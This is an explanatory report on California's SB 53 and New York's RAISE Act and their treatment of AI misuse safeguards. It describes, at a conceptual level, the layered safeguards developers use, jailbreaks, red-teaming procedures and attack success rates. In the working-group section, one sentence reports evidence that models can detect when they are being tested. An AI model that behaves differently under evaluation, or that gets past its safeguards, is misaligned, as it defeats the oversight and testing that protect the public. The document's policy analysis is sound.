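# Frontier AI transparency laws as an alternative to performance standards for misuse safeguards

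## What are misuse safeguards, and how can a law regulate them?

A frontier AI transparency law requires the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's briefing, the state's governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026.

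Both laws cover the measures that developers use to stop people from misusing a model, but neither sets a standard for how well those measures must work. A legislature could have tried to set one, much as food regulators limit the bacteria in meat. Knowing what the measures are and how developers test them makes it easier to judge the choice not to.

### Frontier models and the layers around them

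California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on broad data sets and adaptable to many tasks. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

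These models' broad capabilities make them useful but also make some of them dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that a model trained on virology papers may be better at helping with harmful biology. A developer can justify releasing a model on the grounds that it is too weak to help with a serious attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that once a model is capable of helping, its developer needs explicit measures against misuse. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

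A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with the safeguards they expected leading companies to use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. One reads each request before the model receives it, and another reads the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. Either can block the exchange and log it.

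Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges. A user who keeps making suspicious requests is suspended, then warned and banned, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Access limits restrict a model, or some of its abilities, to approved users. The hypothetical developer also pays people who report weaknesses, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and its classifiers on the weaknesses reported.

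Suppose a nursing student asks a model why some vaccines have to stay cold. Her account is verified, so the access check lets her through. The input classifier detects a biological topic, rates the request harmless and passes it on. Refusal training does not cover such questions, so the model answers that warmth breaks down the ingredients. The output classifier reads the question beside the answer and releases it, and the account monitor has nothing to record. If the developer had set the input classifier too strictly, she would have received a refusal, which would have annoyed a customer without preventing any harm. Bengio and colleagues list this tension between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the problems facing policymakers. The tension also gives developers a commercial reason to keep the filters lenient.

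No single layer is reliable, so developers stack several, an approach called defence-in-depth. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand would pass all three. But wording that fools one classifier may well fool the next, so more requests would probably get through, and only testing can show how many.

### Jailbreaks and how developers measure them

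A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a field. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly as a procedure, automatic or trivial to carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. A universal jailbreak is more serious because an attacker needs to find it only once and can then reuse it at every stage of a long project.

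Developers search for such weaknesses by red-teaming, in which they pay or otherwise reward people to try to defeat the safeguards and show how they did it. Clymer and colleagues propose a procedure in which specialists in the threat first write harmful requests that represent the likely routes to the harm. Each tester tries to get those requests fulfilled, and the developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Constant bans would disrupt the exercise, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty based on how long a separate team needed to get round the identity checks. The developer uses the results to estimate how much effort misuse would take.

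Most published tests report something simpler, the attack success rate: the share of attempts in a test that get past a safeguard. For *n* attempts,

ASR = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*,

where *J* is 1 if a judge (a person or another program) counts the attempt as a success and 0 if not. The formula is easy. The trouble is that two rates are often measurements of different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions: the underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each test must measure its own quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail one or the other. Testers choose different harmful requests, rely on judges of different strictness, and count repeated tries in different ways.

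A safeguard's attack success rate depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If a safeguard fails on one attempt in twenty, the rate is 5 percent with one try per request. If the attacker gets ten independent tries per request, and the attack counts as successful when any of them works, the rate for the same safeguard rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Red-teaming is still useful. A jailbreak that a tester finds is a real weakness, however many other attempts failed, and running the same test before and after a repair can help show a developer whether the repair worked. But a statute that capped the attack success rate at 5 percent would mean little until someone also specified which requests to test, how to judge the responses, and how many attempts to allow.

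### Four forms of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A rule can apply to the firm's planning, its actions, or the outputs of those actions, some of which harm other people.

The oldest kind of rule prescribes a technique, as laws requiring seat belts in cars do. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to run an input classifier on every request. An inspector can easily check compliance with such a rule, but the rule can lock in a method that turns out to be second-best. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of refusal training. Much of the work on it had relied on human feedback about a model's answers, but newer research suggested that changing the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. The paper concludes that standard-setting bodies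 should probably not specify which practices developers must use.

A performance standard specifies the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. For example, if a standard limits workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, the employer may improve the ventilation, change the process or stop using the chemical. For a misuse safeguard, the standard could set a maximum attack success rate, or a minimum number of hours that a skilled red team needs to break through. Firms can then look for the cheapest method that works, but the government has to be able to measure the result.

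Management-based regulation acts at the planning stage. Coglianese and Lazer's main example is the food-safety system HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), which the US Department of Agriculture made compulsory for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant lists the hazards at every step of its process, picks the points where it can control them, and sets its own limit for each point. It must then monitor those points, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors may examine the plan and records later, but they do not approve the plan in advance. A plant violates the rule if its plan does not meet the government's criteria.

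Disclosure rules require a firm to publish information, as food labeling rules do. Coglianese and Lazer do not count disclosure as a separate instrument. They treat it as a goal of regulation if its purpose is to inform the public, and as an "elementary" form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers more aware of the harm their firm does. Disclosure is still worth listing here as a fourth form, because a law can require a firm to publish facts about its safeguards without requiring it to plan anything.

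Regulators also combine these forms. The Department of Agriculture backs its HACCP rule with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which are performance standards. It does not rely on those limits alone, because inspectors can test only some samples and meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results arrive.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right form of regulation depends on how much it costs the government to measure the output, and on how similar the regulated firms are to each other and how little they change over time. Performance standards work best when measurement is cheap, while prescribed techniques work best when firms are similar and their technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds, because the firms know far more than the regulator does.

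Misuse safeguards fit that last description fairly well, though not perfectly. The regulated firms are few and build broadly similar products, so the variety comes mostly from how fast their methods change. Measurement is difficult but possible, as the red-teaming procedure above suggests. The benefit the theory identifies is also only potential, because it depends on whether the regulator can make firms plan seriously and then carry out their plans.

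### Publishing a plan and having to follow it

A management-based law can require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show why this choice matters. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff *M*, which the firm learns only after it has planned, and which is negative if the measures cost more than they earn. The expected penalty for making no plan is *P*₁, and the expected penalty for making a plan and then ignoring it is *P*₂. Once the firm has a plan, it has already spent *C*, so it carries out the plan only if *M* > −*P*₂.

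When *M* is positive, a duty to plan may be enough. Massachusetts relied on this in its Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires large users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans to use less, but not to follow the plans or publish them. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. That is encouraging, though the results were self-reported and using fewer chemicals often saves money. When *M* is negative, a firm ignores its plan unless *P*₂ is larger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most often lack sufficient reason to plan or to follow through, so the law has to require both, as HACCP does.

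Costly misuse safeguards are probably like food safety in this respect. A stricter classifier uses more computing power and turns away some legitimate users, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on third parties. Developers will adopt some safeguards to protect their reputations, but there is no reason to expect that motive to produce all the protection the public would want.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine management-based regulation with disclosure. Under both, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The same wording appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) classifies almost all Western regulation of AI so far, mandatory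 or voluntary, as management-based. Descriptions of SB 53 have tended to stress disclosure. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", and Brookings describes it as governance by transparency.

Those descriptions leave out the words "comply with". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run an output classifier on every answer about dangerous pathogens, and later switches the classifier off. A pure disclosure law would at most require the developer to correct what it had published. Under "publish and follow", switching off the classifier is a violation unless the developer has first changed its framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which applies both to a developer that fails to publish and to one that "fails to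 comply with its own frontier AI framework". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gives "enforced self-regulation" as another name for rules of this kind.

The weakness is that developers write the commitments they must follow. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms tend to produce plans that minimise their own costs, and that requiring firms to carry out their plans can make this worse, because an ambitious plan becomes a liability. Publication may encourage stronger commitments, since customers, researchers and rival companies can read a weak framework and complain about it. The Massachusetts law lacked this public pressure because it kept plans confidential.

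Enforcement is the other weakness. The expected penalty *P*₂ is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so deterrence depends heavily on detection. Anyone can read a framework on a developer's website, but outsiders cannot see whether a classifier is running on its servers.

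The case for this form of law therefore depends on whether requiring developers to publish and follow their own frameworks leads to better misuse safeguards than they would have built anyway, and whether outsiders can tell if developers are complying.

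## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require?

The two laws share most of their wording because New York rewrote its act on California's model. The New York legislature passed its original bill in June 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. She signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the final version adopts California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Summaries of the RAISE Act from before the March signing often describe the earlier version, which will never take effect.

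### Who has to comply

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines two tiers of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one with revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that threshold, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

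Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report certain incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a framework and summarise their risk assessments, and the penalties apply only to them. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns only $200 million a year would have to publish the basic report, but would face no fine under either act for failing to do so.

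Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use or build on another company's model are outside both tiers. It is less clear whether fine-tuning is covered, which matters for misuse because someone who downloads a model with public weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The threshold counts the computing behind the original model as well as any later changes. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that someone who adds a little training to another company's model is not covered. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, advises companies that fine-tune models to look closely at their position.

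According to the New York State Senate's text, the amended RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Because the main commercial models are available nationwide, SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably cover the same companies.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The laws require a framework to address only catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term determines which misuse safeguards they cover. Both acts define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does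 not count.

Size alone is not enough. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

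The laws apply most directly to safeguards against help with weapons, the clearest case of misuse. A developer whose model could guide a novice through making a pathogen must address that danger in its framework. The term "expert-level" excludes help that a school textbook could give.

The clause on cyberattacks and other crimes applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal wants to shut down a chain of hospitals and demand a ransom. If he gives an AI agent the goal and leaves it to work alone, the attack clearly falls within the definition. If he has the model write each piece of the attack, then checks the code and launches it himself, the attack may not qualify because a human supervises every step, even though the damage could be identical. Neither law defines "meaningful" oversight, so a court would have to decide the cases in between. On this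 reading, a developer could satisfy both laws without describing any safeguard against hackers who direct a model closely.

The clause on evading control is mainly about a model's own behaviour. It fits misuse poorly because a jailbroken model does what its user wants, although someone could argue that the model has escaped its developer's control.

The definition has three exceptions. The first two exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government and from harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The third, which matters more for misuse, excludes information that is publicly available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore defend a dangerous answer by pointing to a published paper, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Many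 difficult cases will involve a model that gathers scattered facts into a usable plan, because the plan may not be public even if each fact is.

The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that builds up gradually. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but none would meet the threshold.

### What a framework has to describe

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. Four of them bear directly on misuse safeguards:

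- setting thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying mitigations, which include misuse safeguards, on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations.

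The rest of the list covers outside standards and best practices, updates to the framework, security of unreleased model weights, response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

The law sets no required level for any of these items. Suppose one developer writes that four employees will attack its safeguards for a day, and that it will release the model if a senior manager finds the remaining risk acceptable. Another writes that outside specialists will attack the safeguards for 200 hours, and that it will hold the model back if anyone finds a universal jailbreak. Both have described how they review the adequacy of their mitigations, so both seem to comply with this part of the law. The attorney general would have no obvious ground for telling the first developer to do more.

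SB 53 may set a different kind of minimum. It defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the state could argue that a document with no real measures is not a framework. The penalties also apply to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a document that omits a required topic, such as third-party testing, is presumably not compliant. It is less clear whether a developer could be penalized for writing, truthfully, that it does not use third parties, since that arguably describes its approach.

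New York's version is slightly stricter because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten matters. A developer that promised only "robust mitigations" would struggle to argue that it had met this requirement, but a detailed account of a weak safeguard would still satisfy it.

The item on outside standards could become more important if a standards body published an accepted test of jailbreak resistance. Every large developer would then have to describe how it approaches incorporating that test into its framework. A developer could still decline to use the test, but would have to do so publicly.

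California's legislature was aware that publication might not be enough. It wrote in SB 53's findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the law's operative sections contain no general duty of care.

The attorney general can enforce the developer's duty to follow its framework, but the strength of that duty depends on how specifically the framework is written. Investigators can check a promise to run a particular classifier, but a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards gives them very little to check, because the developer can usually explain why what it did was appropriate. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

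### Reports on each new model

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Apart from the restrictions, these details provide little information about safeguards.

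For each new model, a large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and summarise any other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. It can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with new models.

Neither act requires the report to include an attack success rate, the hours red-teamers spent, or the jailbreaks they found. How much a reader learns about the safeguards depends mostly on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised to have outsiders test its classifiers before each release, its report should summarise that test. If it promised only to consider whether its safeguards are adequate, a sentence confirming it did so may be enough.

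Between releases, a developer must publish a new report only if it substantially changes the model, and its own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. But many safeguards are separate from the model. A developer that loosened an input classifier would probably not need to publish a new report, even though misuse had become easier. If its framework promised the stricter setting, the developer would be in breach, but the public would have no new document showing this.

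A company must produce a transparency report when it releases a model to the public, but not when it gives the model only to its own staff. Instead, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services, while New York has to agree to the change. According to the National Law Review guide, New York's regulator expects each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

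These summaries are confidential and exempt from the states' public records laws. They could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, when the developer may not yet have built the filters that customers will face. Outside researchers might notice a weak assessment more quickly than an emergency-services office would, but they will not see the summaries.

### False statements and redactions

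Both acts prohibit any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. The prohibition presumably covers a chief executive's interview as well as a system card, because it is not limited to official documents.

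A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with nerve agents, and a week later a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak. The company has probably not broken the law if it had tested the filters properly and believed the results, but the defence fails if its own red team had reported the same jailbreak before the announcement.

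The defence covers only statements. A company that switches off a promised classifier by mistake has still failed to comply with its framework, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful about what they promise. They may also have a reason to publish fewer numbers, since a company cannot misstate a success rate it never claims.

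Developers may also remove information from the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Some redaction is sensible for misuse safeguards, since a report that explained exactly which wording gets past a classifier would help attackers. But the most useful evidence about a safeguard's weaknesses is often the most dangerous to publish. A developer could properly disclose that outsiders had tested its filters while withholding how they broke them. It could also try to withhold an embarrassing success rate on the same grounds, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to approve redactions before publication. Under the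 five-year rule, an investigator could at least compare the redacted and unredacted versions later.

### Penalties and regulators

Most differences between the laws concern deadlines and enforcement.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
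| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Rulemaking power | Narrow: may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | General: may issue rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication duties |
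| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Both states apply the listed penalties to the same failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the framework. Even New York's higher maximum for repeat violations is only 0.6 percent of the smallest covered company's annual revenue.

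The total could be larger, because the acts do not specify how to count violations. Suppose a developer had promised to run a classifier, but it was off for 30 days. A court might treat the whole lapse as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California. If it counted each day separately, the maximum would be $30 million. Neither developers nor the state can be confident about the maximum penalty until a court decides such a case.

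The more important difference may be in rulemaking. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no general power to add to what a framework or transparency report must contain. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to some definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them.

New York's office can issue rules to implement the act. It can also consider new reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly require developers to publish their jailbreak test results in a common format. A cap on the attack success rate would be much harder to defend, because the act's examples of additional requirements all concern information, and a cap would regulate the safeguard itself.

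### New York's office in late 2026

The office now has a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and a small staff. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reports that Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director a little over three months before the law was due to take effect.

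DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), large developers must register there before 1 January 2027, and members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents to the office. To register, a developer must file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and the people who will answer the state's questions. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, so DIGIT does not rely entirely on the state budget.

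A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year, which is a trivial sum for these firms. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state may take other action against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

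Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will also test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

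This goes further than California's law, but it is still preparation. DIGIT does not have to publish its first annual report until January 2028, so outsiders may have to wait until then to judge how closely it reads the frameworks it receives.

### Could federal law override the state laws?

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

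In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not itself repeal any state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

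A lawsuit can still have an effect before a judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law from 2024, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before a court had decided either case. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important testing requirements.

Transparency laws are less demanding than Colorado's original act, but they have still met opposition. A Utah bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as SB 53 does. In February 2026, the White House told a leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

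Congress could preempt the state laws more securely but so far has not. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a national rule then tried narrower versions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026.

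The following month, they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would block any substantive new state rules on how AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Part of the case for a national rule is the cost of complying with differing state requirements. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December 2026 panel that these requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument has less force for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they place their main duties on a handful of very large companies, and a single framework could satisfy most of both laws. Doug Fiefia,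 the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected on the same panel that a three-year freeze would prevent states from responding to new risks.

The politics have since moved in the states' favour, with Democrats winning majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. If the final version required incident reports within 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but New York's could stay. However, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

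### Could the laws violate freedom of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people speak, so a developer could argue that a compulsory framework forces it to express opinions.

The most relevant precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court decided in September 2024. A California law had required large social media companies to report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued. The court concluded that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment, even though the law was presented as a transparency measure. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they required companies to take positions on controversial questions instead of simply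 describing the terms of a product. The state therefore had to meet the most demanding legal test, and the court thought that a narrower law could have served the state's aim.

Parts of a frontier AI framework look somewhat similar. A developer has to explain which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and experts disagree about both. A company challenging SB 53 would probably focus on these requirements. It would have a weaker case against the duty to publish a model's release date or supported languages, since courts are usually more lenient toward laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product.

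California could reply that a framework concerns the safety of the developer's product, so it is closer to a product warning than to a statement about hate speech. It could add that developers choose their own thresholds and do not have to adopt the state's view of any political dispute. The reply is reasonable, but the social media companies could also choose their own definitions, and that did not persuade the court.

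The duty to follow a framework raises less of a speech problem, because running a classifier is conduct. But this duty would be much harder to enforce without the duty to publish, since a developer could keep its commitments private or make none. Both acts allow a court to strike down one provision and keep the rest. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York, which is in the Second Circuit, so a successful challenge to SB 53 would not automatically defeat the RAISE Act.

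## Why did lawmakers not set a required level of safeguard robustness?

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in August 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and barred them from releasing models that were too dangerous. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote the narrower SB 53. Lawmakers dropped the standard of care in SB 53, but neither bill specified how many jailbreak attempts a safeguard must withstand.

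### The duty of care in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against such harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models that gave "precise instructions" for such a cyberattack as well as models that carried one out, so it included cases where a hacker directs a model closely, which SB 53 may leave out.

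Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law: the care that a reasonable person would take in a similar situation. A court applies it to the facts of each case, usually after something has gone wrong. SB 1047 listed four considerations for the court, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was better or worse than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
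- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

Because the standard compared each developer with others, it could have risen over time. Once most companies ran output classifiers, a company without one would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would not have had to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

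The ban on release was stricter. A developer could not release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was closer to a performance standard because it concerned the risk that remained after the developer had finished its work. But applying that term requires judgment, so a developer and the attorney general could have agreed that a jailbreak worked once in 1,000 attempts and still disagreed about whether the risk was unreasonable.

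SB 1047 also addressed vague promises, which SB 53 mostly does not. It would have required developers to state their protocols' requirements objectively and in enough detail for outsiders to easily check compliance. If a violation harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

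An earlier draft of SB 1047 came closer to letting the state set robustness levels. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a new Frontier Model Division would have issued standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities. The division could perhaps have written a jailbreak test. The bill that reached Newsom required developers only to consider the state's guidance, along with industry practice and federal guidance.

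### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems were developing.

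Newsom's objections did not concern jailbreak tests or the state's ability to measure a safeguard, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His objection about size is also hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year later, since that law also singles out the largest models. One explanation is that a law with lighter requirements can be less precise about whom it covers, because a mistake does less harm to the company.

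Politics probably mattered too. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from a non-profit concerned with AI risk, attributes the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) also cites the technology industry's objections.

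In a California Senate press release, Wiener replied that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 partly addresses that complaint by making the commitments enforceable, but it leaves their content to the companies.

### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for a policy framework. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but gave a better reason for caution than the veto message had. It described current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. It also cited new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test might underestimate the harm a model would do after release.

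The group reported that evidence of models' ability to help novices with weapons had grown even between its draft in March 2025 and its final version in June. Lawmakers therefore faced what an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma. Rules made early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but harm may occur while lawmakers wait for better evidence.

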